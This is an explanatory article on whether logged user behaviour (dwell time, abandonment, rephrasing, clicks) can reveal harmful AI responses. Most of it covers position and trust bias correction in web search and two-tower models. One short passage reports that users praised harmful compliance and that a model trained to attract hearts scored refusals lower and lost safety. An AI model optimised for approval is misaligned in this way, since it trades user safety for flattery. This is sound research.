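# Inferring whether an AI response was harmful from implicit user behaviour

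## What users do after a response, and what it might reveal

People who use an AI assistant seldom tell its developer whether an answer was good. But a service such as ChatGPT stores what the user typed, what the model replied and when, and developers search these records for hints about which replies worked and which did harm. Researchers use the term implicit feedback for behaviour that a system records during ordinary use, such as reading time or a repeated question. Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

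Engineers have trained search engines on implicit feedback, mainly clicks, since the early 2000s. Chat offers few links to click, so developers of assistants have to rely on other user behaviour. Many developers want to know whether a response displeased the user. It is harder to infer whether the response harmed anyone, because users may be pleased with a harmful response.

### Why developers turn to behaviour

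Ratings are scarce. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, put the share of users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1 to 3%. They take the figure from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, who offer no measurement of their own for it, so it is probably best to think of it as a rough industry estimate. Firmer numbers come from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from the company's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response. (That is a share of messages, so it does not contradict a figure of 1 to 3% of users.)

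Ratings are scarce, and the people who give them differ from those who don't. Wang and colleagues note that raters often hold extreme opinions. At Meta, hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, including personal writing, recommendations and what the company calls AI bonding, and users often add one to close a chat on a warm note. A developer who relied on hearts would learn a fair amount about companionship conversations but very little about answers on drug doses. Developers could ask for ratings more often, but earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite suggests that frequent requests lower satisfaction.

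Every user produces behavioural data, which costs almost nothing to collect, but much of it is uninformative. In a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, an automatic procedure built on GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction in 5%, signs of dissatisfaction in 12%, and neither in more than 80%.

### What a chat log records

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats a chat log as a list of alternating user messages and model responses. For any single response, the useful entry consists of the prompt, the response, the times of both, and the user's next message if there is one. For example, a patient with weak kidneys might ask an assistant at 2:02 how much of a painkiller to take and receive the full reply eight seconds later. If the patient writes again a minute after that, the entry includes the new message and a measurable gap before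 it; otherwise, it ends with the reply.

Such log entries provide three signals. Dwell time is how long a user stays on a page or response before the next recorded action. Abandonment is ending a search or conversation with no further recorded action. Rephrasing is asking for the same thing again in different words. When a user abandons a conversation, there is no next action, so the log holds no dwell time for the last response unless the app also records scrolling or the closing of the window.

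The meaning of a signal is rarely obvious from the log entry alone. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) includes a real entry alongside the user's own feedback. The user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed an AI-written overview for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The long viewing time could mean that the user was interested or that the overview was tedious to read, and the new query could mean that the overview had failed. On the feedback form, the user ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank. So the long viewing time went with a complaint about length, but the user seems to have adopted the suggested layout and moved on to colours.

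Designers of automatic detectors disagree about how to interpret the same user behaviour. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, gives an abruptly ended session the same full weight as a thumbs-down and treats a sudden change of topic as a hint that the user gave up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' messages to an AI assistant, instead labels a change of topic "Cannot Judge".

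Some evidence supports the more cautious rule. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could identify the ChatGPT responses that users had marked as dissatisfying from what those users wrote next. The best method scored about 33%, where guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect method 100%. In one of the errors, a programmer had moved on to another piece of code, and classifiers that were also given the preceding response labelled the switch as dissatisfaction. The weight that *TRACE* gives to abandonment looks even harder to defend for an assistant that answers questions, since a user who gets a good answer has a reason to leave.

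### Satisfaction, quality and harm

Even if an analyst interprets the signals correctly, they might indicate any of three different things. Satisfaction is the user's judgement of a response at the time. Quality is how well the response does its task, as judged by someone able to check it. Harm means the response leaves the user or someone else worse off, whether or not the user knows it.

The patient with weak kidneys can illustrate all three. The assistant replies in clear, friendly prose and recommends a dose that suits healthy kidneys but is too high for this patient. The patient is satisfied with the answer, but a pharmacist would judge it wrong. Whether harm follows depends on what happens after the chat. The patient may take the tablets for a fortnight, or a pharmacist may catch the mistake at the counter. The log is identical in both cases, and the patient sends no further message.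 If the assistant had correctly told the patient to avoid the drug altogether, the patient might well have been annoyed and rephrased the question, which would have looked worse in the log.

Experiments confirm that people can be satisfied with poor answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected patients' questions from a telemedicine site, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians to judge the answers' accuracy. Lay readers then rated a selection of answers without knowing the source. On a five-point scale for completeness and satisfaction, answers that the physicians had judged inaccurate averaged 3.77 and doctors' own answers 3.55, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice. They were only imagining themselves as the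 patient, which may have made them less careful than someone with a real symptom, and GPT-3 is a very old model. But the finding is more about readers than models, and it is not clear why a newer model's better prose would make errors easier for them to spot.

An answer's quality score may not show how much harm it could cause. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether the medication of 100 elderly hospital patients needed adjusting for their kidney function. They gave each of the 1,600 answers a quality score and a rating of the harm it could cause, from none to death. Google's Gemini had a median quality score of only 42.9% in German, but its median harm rating was "none". An answer can lose points for missing references and still recommend a safe dose. Only 8 of the 21 points concern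 the doses, so an answer with every dose wrong could in principle still get 13 points for completeness, references and a suitable caution.

The chatbots in that study date from October 2024, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the risk from medication advice depends on the task and the model. It cites a test on haemorrhoid questions in which no model gave directly harmful advice. The painkiller example depends only on some answers being wrong but well written.

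### From the response to the log

After the assistant responds, the user perceives something about the response, correctly or not, and then does something, and the system records part of what the user did. Evidence of harm can be lost at each step. Harm is noticed if the user recognises it in time to react before the log ends, and unnoticed otherwise, even if it becomes plain later.

The patient who trusts the wrong dose does not notice the error, so their reaction to the response does not reveal it. How often users miss an error depends heavily on the error. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people saw fifteen chatbot answers about common symptoms, five of them inaccurate. They trusted the inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, so users do notice some errors. Even so, between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each inaccurate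 answer as accurate, and a further 11% to 31% were neutral. False alarms were also common, with almost 30% rejecting one of the accurate answers about a child with a high fever. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's check, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also asked participants outright whether each answer was accurate, which probably made participants more alert to errors than someone who just wants to know what to take.

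Harm to a third party often disappears at the same step, in this case because the person harmed is not in the conversation. In the prompts that Barbonus and colleagues wrote, a physician asks the question and the physician's patient takes the tablets. One scenario in Denecke and Gabarron's survey concerns a feverish child. The physician or parent may behave like any satisfied user, and their reading times and follow-up questions reflect only what they themselves think of the answer.

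Users may notice harm only after the conversation has ended, so the chat log won't record their reaction. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who replaced table salt with sodium bromide and, three months later, arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, poisoning caused by long exposure to bromide. The case illustrates the delay, but it is weaker evidence of what the chatbot did, because his doctors could not verify the exchange with ChatGPT, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

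Users may recognise that a response is harmful but reward it because it is what they wanted. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen ones and found the praised exchanges slightly more toxic. In some examples, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and some did so to coax it into harmful tasks. Using Meta's data, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions and found that it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only marginally.

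Harm that a user notices can still go unrecorded. If a patient spots a wrong dose, closes the window and telephones a pharmacist, the log contains only an abandoned conversation, just as it would if the patient had believed the whole response.

### Confounders, randomised tests and identifiability

Another obstacle is that behaviour has causes besides the response. A confounder is something that affects both which response a user gets and how the user behaves. The length of a patient's medication list could be one. For one of the chatbots that Barbonus and colleagues tested, quality fell as the number of drugs rose. A physician with fifteen drugs to check would presumably also spend longer on the reply, whether or not it was good. An analyst who saw long dwell times alongside poor answers might conclude that long reading indicates a bad answer, when the medication list had produced both.

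The standard defence is a randomised test, which technology companies call an A/B test. It assigns each user a version at random, so with many users the version is the only systematic difference between the groups. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta's users to one of three variants of a model, two of which the company had trained to attract hearts. The variant with the strongest such training received 28% more hearts than the variant with none. Because the assignment was random, the training must have caused the increase. The increase doesn't show that users were better off, and there is some reason to doubt that they were, because the same variant scored lower on Meta's automatic measures of helpfulness and safety.

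A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit the data, given an unlimited amount of data. If every patient who asks about a dose reads the answer for forty seconds and leaves, whether the dose is right or wrong, the logged behaviour will look the same when 1% of the answers are wrong as when 20% are. A million more entries would make the estimate of average reading time more precise, but would leave the share of wrong answers just as uncertain. Telling the two cases apart would require something other than behaviour, such as a pharmacist's check of the answers. Web search researchers met a milder form of this problem early, since users may leave a result unclicked because it is irrelevant or because they didn't notice it. They based their corrections on the examination hypothesis, which assumes that users click a result only if they look at it and find it relevant.

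## Web search: correcting clicks for position bias

People mostly click search results near the top of the page. Search engines try to put the best results there, so some of those clicks reflect good results, while others reflect position bias, the tendency to look at and click items because of where they appear. Researchers have had to run experiments to separate the two, because click logs don't record where users looked or what they would have clicked if the order had been different.

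### Eye-tracking experiments

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings, out of 34 in the first round, looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Results below about the sixth, which students usually had to scroll to see, got much less attention.

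The first result may have received more clicks because it was more relevant. To test this, the researchers ran another round in which software could reorder Google's results before students saw them. Of the sixteen students with usable recordings, six saw Google's original order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected any manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

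Across the normal and exchanged groups, the judges rated the top two results equally relevant in 79 cases. Students clicked only the upper result in 20 of them and only the lower one in 4. In the 56 cases where the judges preferred the lower result, students still clicked only the upper one 15 times and only the lower one 9 times. These counts come from just eleven students, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the preference for the upper result is clear. Visibility probably doesn't explain it, since students in the first round had looked at both positions about equally. The researchers attributed it to trust in Google's ranking and called it trust bias.

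Students who got the reversed list clicked less often and lower on the page, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66, so they did not choose by position alone. But they also chose worse results. Among clicks on the top five places, the average result ranked 3.27th in the judges' order, against 2.67th for the other two groups. A click therefore seems to mean that a result looked better than the alternatives the user saw, not necessarily that it was good.

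One early remedy was to use clicks only for comparisons. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the analyst infers that the third is more relevant than the second. These inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time in the first round, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. However, this rule can only favour a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that an engine trained on such comparisons tends to reverse its own ranking. They instead estimated how likely users were to look at each result and adjusted the clicks accordingly, which requires a model of how clicks come about.

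### Models of a click

The simplest model is the examination hypothesis, which Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, in *Predicting Clicks*, proposed for search advertisements:

P(click) = P(looked at) × P(relevant)

The usual version is the position-based model. In it, the chance that a user looks at a result depends only on its rank, and the chance that the user finds it relevant depends only on the query and the document. If 30% of users look at the fifth result and half of users would find it relevant, 15% click it.

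The cascade model assumes that users read from the top down and leave at the first result that seems worthwhile, so their chance of reaching the third result depends on the two above it as well as on its rank. On a page where each of those two has a 50% chance of satisfying the user, only a quarter of users reach the third. On a page where each has a 10% chance, 81% do. Assuming the same level of attention for both pages would be wrong for at least one of them. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine, measured how clicks changed, and found that the cascade model best explained clicks in the top few ranks. A model in which attention simply declines with rank fitted the data poorly.

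The cascade model isn't quite right either. It assumes that users decide whether to click each result before looking at the next. Students in the eye-tracking study did tend to read downwards, but 57% of the time they had looked at the second result before clicking the first.

Neither model has room for trust bias, because both assume that users judge a result in the same way wherever it stands. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, therefore distinguished a result's true relevance from the relevance that users perceive. In their model, a user who looks at a relevant result clicks it with probability a, and a user who looks at an irrelevant one clicks it by mistake with probability b. Both probabilities can vary with rank:

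P(click) = P(looked at) × [a × P(relevant) + b × (1 − P(relevant))]

Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. Users who looked at a relevant result were about as likely to click it in fifth place as in first, but mistaken clicks were much more common near the top. This agrees with the eye-tracking study on a much larger scale. However, nobody judged the emails and files for relevance, so the estimates of how often users clicked by mistake come entirely from fitting the model to clicks and depend on the model being right.

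### Inverse propensity weighting

In web search, the propensity of a result is the probability that the user looked at it. Inverse propensity weighting divides the weight of each click by that probability, so clicks on rarely seen results count for more. Statisticians had used the method in other fields before Joachims and colleagues (2016) applied it to training search engines on clicks.

Under the examination hypothesis, a user clicks with probability p × r, where p is the propensity and r is the relevance. If each click counts as 1/p and each non-click as zero, the average count per user is p × r × 1/p = r, so the effect of position cancels out.

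Suppose 1,000 users see a page with two results. 80% of them look at result A, which gets 240 clicks. Result B is further down the page, where only 20% look, and it gets 120 clicks. To correct for position bias, each click is divided by the share of users who look at that position, so a click on A counts as 1.25 and a click on B counts as 5. The weighted totals are 300 for A and 600 for B. Dividing these by the 1,000 users gives estimated relevances of 0.3 and 0.6, so B should rank above A even though A got twice as many clicks.

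With this method, the analyst never has to decide why someone didn't click, because only clicks enter the sum. But every relevant result must have some chance of attention. If nobody looks at the fortieth result, it gets no clicks to weight. The propensity must also depend only on things the analyst can observe. If eager users scroll further and click more, and the log doesn't identify them, a propensity based on rank alone will be wrong.

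Joachims and colleagues proved that if users click irrelevant results by mistake at the same rate at every rank, and click relevant ones more often than that, the estimates will be off but the best ranking will still score highest, given enough data. Trust bias is more damaging because the rate of mistakes changes with rank. Suppose users who look at an irrelevant result click it 20% of the time at A's rank and never at B's, and always click a relevant one. Weighting still gives A a relevance of 0.3, but its true relevance is only 0.125, since 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.3.

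*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for trust bias. The remedy is to subtract the expected number of mistaken clicks as well as rescale. For A, 80% of users look and 20% of those would click even an irrelevant result, which accounts for 16 points of the 24% click rate. Dividing the remaining 8 points (0.08) by 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) gives the correct 0.125. An analyst can do this only by knowing the rate of mistaken clicks.

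### Estimating propensities

Search engines don't usually track their users' eyes, so analysts have to estimate propensities from clicks. The cleanest way to do this is to move results around at random. If 20% of users click a result when it is in first place and 5% click it when it is in fourth, its relevance hasn't changed, so under the position-based model users must be a quarter as likely to look at fourth place as at first. These ratios are enough for ranking, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change the order of the results.

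Joachims and colleagues tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random position in the top 21. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 relative to first place, so a click there would count roughly eight times as much as a click at the top. They then trained a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks, using these weights. In a live test that mixed results from two rankings and compared their clicks, the new ranking did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned one.

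Random swaps make the results worse for some users, so companies are reluctant to use them. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a way to use ranking changes that have already happened. Companies often update their ranking software and run A/B tests of competing versions, so the log may contain the same document for the same query in second place under one version and fifth under another. Analysts can treat such pairs like deliberate swaps, after adjusting for how often each version put the document in each place. This works if each query was assigned to a version at random. If the engine moved the document based on information about the user, relevance may have changed along with position.

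Even random swaps can't separate attention from trust. When a result loses clicks after moving down the page, fewer people may be looking at it, or those who look may trust it less. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had to estimate trust bias by fitting their full model to the logs. They ran a live test on Gmail search, with about 100 million queries for each version. Compared with a ranking that used propensities from random swaps, a ranking corrected for trust raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33%, a small but statistically significant gain.

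Small propensities make the estimate noisy even when they are correct, because it then depends on a few heavily weighted clicks. In the example with 1,000 users, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.02 for A's relevance and 0.05 for B's. If only 2% of users looked at B's rank, each click would count fifty times and the standard error would rise to 0.17, too large for a useful comparison with A. Analysts often treat any propensity below a floor, say 0.1, as if it were equal to the floor. This is called clipping, and it makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

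In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranking trained on raw clicks beat the weighted one when data were scarce. With more data, the weighted ranking kept improving while the raw one hardly changed, because extra clicks reduce random error but not bias. The simulations also showed that overestimating a small propensity does little damage, while underestimating it can do a lot. For example, underestimating B's propensity as 0.1 instead of 0.2 would make B's estimated relevance 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

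### A test on Baidu's logs

The live tests on the article search engine and Gmail judged each ranking by the clicks it received, so they don't show whether the results were better by any other standard. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has released data on more than 1.2 billion searches from April 2022, along with experts' relevance ratings for the results of about 7,000 queries. In tests published with the data, four correction methods did no better overall than raw clicks when judged by those ratings.

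Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) had reasons to distrust that finding. A random shuffle of the results scored higher than every model in the original comparison, and the original researchers had taken their propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's logs. For *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager and colleagues removed placeholder documents, which made up about a fifth of the data, and trained new models on 1.8 million searches. They compared six correction methods with three uncorrected ones, tuning each method's settings and repeating each run five times.

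Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar results, with users' attention concentrated heavily at the top of the ranking. Hager and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted clicks outside its training data and how well its ranking matched expert judgments. The figures below are for models that score each result separately, using text features from a language model they trained themselves. The expert score gives credit for relevant results in the top ten, and more credit for those ranked higher.

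| Method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Agreement with experts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| BM25, a word-matching formula | none | 9.54 |

The two-tower model and RegressionEM both learn the effects of position and relevance together from the clicks. All three corrections improved click prediction with every set of text features. None of them improved agreement with the experts much, and inverse propensity weighting made it slightly but significantly worse. Correction produced small, significant gains in models that considered the whole list of results at once, for example from 7.84 to 7.89. Without correction, changing the training objective to one that compares results with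 each other raised the score from 7.55 to 8.23.

Corrections had larger effects when the researchers trained whole language models on the clicks, but they did not reliably improve the results. The two-tower method raised the expert score from 7.25 to 7.46, inverse propensity weighting lowered it from 7.25 to 6.30, and the best of these models used no correction.

The improvement in click prediction isn't surprising, because a model that accounts for users favouring the top of the page will predict their clicks better even if it has learned nothing new about the documents. The lack of progress on the expert ratings is harder to explain. Hager and colleagues doubt that the logs had too little variation in position to separate bias from relevance, because their estimates of position bias agreed. They consider other explanations, including more complicated user behaviour, a production ranking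 that was already strong, and disagreement between experts and users about what is relevant.

Another of their explanations, a mismatch between the training and test data, looks especially plausible given the last row of the table. BM25 only matches words in the query to words in the document, without using clicks, yet it beat every model trained on them. The models were trained on results that Baidu placed in its top ten, while the experts also rated documents from among the top thousand candidates. Many of those were probably poor matches that BM25 rejects easily but that were rare in the models' training data. If so, the test partly measured a skill that position correction could not improve. The Baidu result is good evidence that better click prediction need not bring better agreement with experts, but weaker evidence that the corrections are wrong. It also comes from a single search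 engine.

Later researchers have mostly tried to model user behaviour more realistically. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, let propensities differ between users, since some people read further down the page than others. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) returns to Baidu's data with propensities for whole queries. Its training set leaves out searches with no click in the top ten. Hager and colleagues had kept those searches because a model needs them to learn how often people click at all.

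These refinements may not be enough. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) points out that good search engines put relevant results at the top, so position and relevance are closely correlated in real logs and hard to separate. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that whether two-tower models can separate them depends on similar documents appearing at different ranks. According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), most methods still combine all of a user's biases into a single propensity, which makes it difficult to correct for position bias and trust bias together.

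### Seeing a result and judging it

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for whether a user saw a result, but it assumes that a user who saw the result could judge it. It recovers what Agarwal and colleagues call perceived relevance, which equals true relevance only if users make no mistakes.

For web search this is often a fair assumption. People usually know what they are looking for, and a short summary tells them a good deal about the page behind it. In the second round of the eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues (2005) inferred users' preferences from the results they skipped and clicked. These inferences matched judges' opinions 83% of the time for summaries and 78% for full pages, a drop that could be due to chance. Even so, users can easily tell whether they have succeeded at a task like finding a chef's homepage.

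Unlike a search engine, a chatbot normally gives one reply, and the user reads it, so the propensity is close to 1 and weighting changes almost nothing. (Position can still matter when an app shows two replies side by side.) Suppose 1,000 patients with weak kidneys ask about a painkiller and are given a dose that is too high. All of them read the reply, and 50 object. The weighted rate of objections is 5%, the same as the raw rate. The other 950 patients saw the dose but misjudged it, so they still look satisfied after the correction for exposure.

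The correction for trust bias is closer to what an analyst would need here, because it accounts for users who see a result and misjudge it. But Agarwal and colleagues could estimate mistaken clicks only because similar results appeared at different ranks, where users trusted them to different degrees. A single chat reply has no rank, so an analyst can't estimate patients' mistakes that way.

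## Two-tower click models: when relevance cannot be recovered

Inverse propensity weighting needs a separate estimate of how much attention each rank gets. Many companies skip that step and train a two-tower model, which estimates attention and relevance together from the same clicks. YouTube has used one to recommend videos, and Airbnb and Yandex have used them for search. Sometimes, however, many combinations of attention and relevance fit the clicks.

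Each tower is a neural network. The relevance tower takes in facts about the query and the document, such as how many words they share, and produces a relevance score. The bias tower takes in facts about the display, such as the document's rank or the user's device, and produces a bias score. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability:

P(click) = σ(relevance score + bias score), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

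The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a document has a relevance score of −0.4, and the bias score is 0 for first place and −1 for second. The model then predicts that 40% of users will click the document if it is in first place and 20% if it is in second. Training adjusts both towers until the predictions match the logged clicks. To rank new results, the company uses only the relevance tower.

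Two-tower models that add scores differ slightly from the examination hypothesis, which multiplies probabilities. But both are meant to separate a document's effect on its click rate from the effect of how it is displayed, and they fail in similar ways.

### Better rankings, worse models

In *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) simulated clicks on rankings of varying quality. The more closely a document's rank followed its true relevance, the worse the relevance tower became. If this holds outside simulations, a company that improves its search engine makes its next model harder to train.

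Zhang and colleagues blamed confounding by the logging policy, the system that determined what users saw while the data were collected. Under a good logging policy, a document's rank is a clue to its relevance. If the ranking were perfect, the bias tower could predict clicks from rank alone, and the relevance tower could produce random scores without making the predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues compared this to an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them.

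*Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports a similar problem, in which giving the model each listing's position seemed to hurt its relevance predictions. Airbnb's engineers hid the position at random in 15% of training examples, a technique called dropout, so that the model would rely on it less. They didn't hide it more often because that would have made the estimate of position bias worse.

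Zhang and colleagues also tested a form of dropout, as well as gradient reversal, which trains the bias tower to discard information that would help it predict relevance. In a four-week live test on a web store, gradient reversal significantly increased clicks compared with an ordinary model.

*Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same problem distorts estimates of attention. Suppose all users look at the first result and 80% look at the second. A good search engine ranks first the documents that 60% of users would find relevant and ranks second those that 30% would, so the click rates are 60% and 24%. A model that attributed the whole drop in clicks to attention would estimate that the second result gets 40% as much attention as the first, when the true figure is 80%.

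Luo and colleagues address this by learning how the logging policy scores documents, holding that part of the model fixed, and then estimating the effect of each rank as if every document were equally likely to appear there. This improved rankings in tests with simulated clicks.

### Clicks that fit more than one answer

The trouble may also be that the logs lack the necessary information. Suppose result A always appears first and 40% of users click it, while result B always appears second and 20% click it. Under the examination hypothesis, each click rate is attention multiplied by relevance, and all of these combinations fit:

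| Users who look at first place | Users who look at second place | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% | 40% | 80% |

B may be half as relevant as A, equally relevant, or twice as relevant. The predicted click rates are exactly 40% and 20% in every row, so another million searches with the same ranking would not show which row is correct.

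A small experiment would make relevance recoverable without moving B. Suppose the engine shows A in second place to some users, and 20% of them click it, half its click rate in first place. As with Joachims and colleagues' random swaps, the result is the same in both places, so second place must get half as much attention as first. B also gets 20% in second place, so A and B are equally relevant.

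Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out exactly when a log contains enough information of this kind. They use the term bias factor for anything about the display that affects attention, such as a rank or a combination of rank and result type. Let r(x) be the true relevance of item x, and let o(t) be the true probability that users look at an item with bias factor t. Let r′ and o′ be the estimates of some rival model. Relevance is identifiable if the following holds for every possible rival:

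If r(x) × o(t) = r′(x) × o′(t) for every pair (x, t) in the log, then r(x) = C × r′(x) for every item x, where C is a single positive constant.

In other words, any model that gets all the click rates right must also get relevance right, apart from one multiplier shared by all items. The example with A and B fails this test. B's relevance quadruples between the first and last rows of the table while A's stays the same, so no single multiplier can turn the relevance values in one row into those in the other.

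### The connected-graph theorem

An analyst can draw a graph to check whether relevance is identifiable from a log. Each bias factor is a dot, and a line joins two dots if some item appears in the log with both. Chen and colleagues proved that relevance is identifiable if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of dots.

Suppose one item appears in both first and second place. A rival model that doubles the item's relevance must halve the attention for both places to match the click rates. If another item appears in second and third place, the rival model must also double that item's relevance and halve the attention for third place. If the graph of places linked by shared items is connected, the model must double every item's relevance and halve the attention for every place.

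If the graph is in two separate pieces, a rival model can double relevance in one piece and triple it in the other, adjusting attention to match. The predicted click rates stay the same, but an item from one piece may now rank above an item from the other when it should rank below. (The proof does not require the rival's estimates to stay below 100%. With that limit, some answers drop out, since A's relevance can't be less than 40%, but there are usually many left.)

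The theorem makes it risky to describe the display in too much detail. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, a large dataset in which every item has its own bias factor. A model could then rate every item as fully relevant and attribute each click rate entirely to the item's display. It would predict clicks perfectly but be useless for ranking. Researchers have good reason to add bias factors because attention depends on more than rank, but each new factor needs a link to the others.

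Real logs can lack these links. Chen and colleagues found this in TianGong-ST, a large dataset of web searches. Combining position and result type gave 20,704 bias factors, and the graph split into 2,900 disconnected pieces. The code for each result type has two parts, and using only one still left 1,106 or 87 pieces, depending on which part was used. With position alone, the graph was connected because some queries recurred in the log with their results in a different order.

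This suggests that past changes in ranking, which *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* uses to measure attention, will often be enough for a model that considers only rank. The amount of data matters too. In Istella-S, another search dataset, position alone gave a connected graph, but random subsets reliably gave one only if they contained more than about half of the data.

### Two repairs and their costs

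One repair is to swap items deliberately. Linking two pieces takes one swap, and linking K pieces takes K − 1, so the full set of bias factors in TianGong-ST would need 2,899 swaps. That is far fewer than random swapping across all queries would require, but it still takes a live experiment that makes some users' results worse. The engine also can't control some bias factors, such as which other results the user clicked.

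Each swap must also reach enough users to give a reliable click rate. If an item's click probabilities in its two places are p₁ and p₂, the random error (measured as a variance) is proportional to 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 2. This is 5.5 for result A, whose rates are 40% and 20%. For an item with rates of 4% and 2%, it is 73, so that item would need about thirteen times as many users for the same precision. Chen and colleagues therefore choose swaps that they expect to get many clicks.

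The other repair is to merge bias factors by assuming that two of them get the same attention. This needs no new data, but it introduces an error if the assumption is wrong. In the example, merging first and second place would make B look half as relevant as A, although the swap showed that they are equally relevant. The method works best for bias factors that are similar, such as neighbouring ranks.

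Chen and colleagues tried both repairs on simulated searches in which the ranks formed two unconnected groups. They used three methods that learn attention and relevance together, and all three predicted click rates almost perfectly before any repair. The table shows how well their relevance estimates correlated with true relevance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Unrepaired | After swapping | After merging |
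|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| RegressionEM | 0.580 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Two-tower model | 0.830 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

In another test with DLA, collecting more clicks did not fix the unrepaired rankings. The simulated users followed the examination hypothesis exactly, so the near-perfect scores after repair confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the repairs would work on clicks from real users.

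The gains were much smaller on real search documents with simulated clicks and 5,000 artificial display contexts. Merging raised a standard ranking score from 0.741 to 0.745 on Yahoo's data and from 0.682 to 0.684 on Istella-S. Chen and colleagues also demonstrated non-identifiability on the Yahoo data by training DLA from two different starting guesses about attention. Both versions predicted clicks equally well, so an analyst with only the clicks would have had no reason to prefer either, but their correlations with true relevance were 0.750 and 0.619.

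### Similar documents can replace swaps

Chen and colleagues' theorem treats each item separately, but most two-tower models calculate relevance from features that many documents share. Hager and colleagues show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that these shared features can make up for missing swaps. Suppose document A always appears first, but a nearly identical document sometimes appears second. If the relevance tower has to give similar documents similar scores, the model must attribute most of the difference in their clicks to rank.

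Hager and colleagues proved that such overlaps can link ranks in the same way as swaps, provided relevance scores change continuously with the features. The result is only approximate. In an additive model, a rival model can raise a rank's bias score and lower the relevance scores of all documents there by the same amount. Without a link, the shifts at two ranks can differ by any amount. With similar documents at both ranks, the shifts can differ by at most 2 × L × d, where d is the distance between the documents' features and L is the most a relevance score can change per unit of distance.

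For example, if L is 1 and d is 0.1, the shifts differ by at most 0.2, which could change the odds of a click by a factor of about 1.2. If L is 20, the limit is 4, or a factor of about 55, and the overlap is nearly useless. Deep neural networks can produce such abrupt changes. Adding features also makes overlap rarer, because documents that match on a few features rarely match on hundreds. Each added bias factor multiplies the number of combinations to link, so five ranks, three content types and two kinds of device make thirty.

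Hager and colleagues therefore advise using fewer features and simpler networks when there is no randomised data. But a simpler model may not be able to represent what users actually do.

### When the model is wrong

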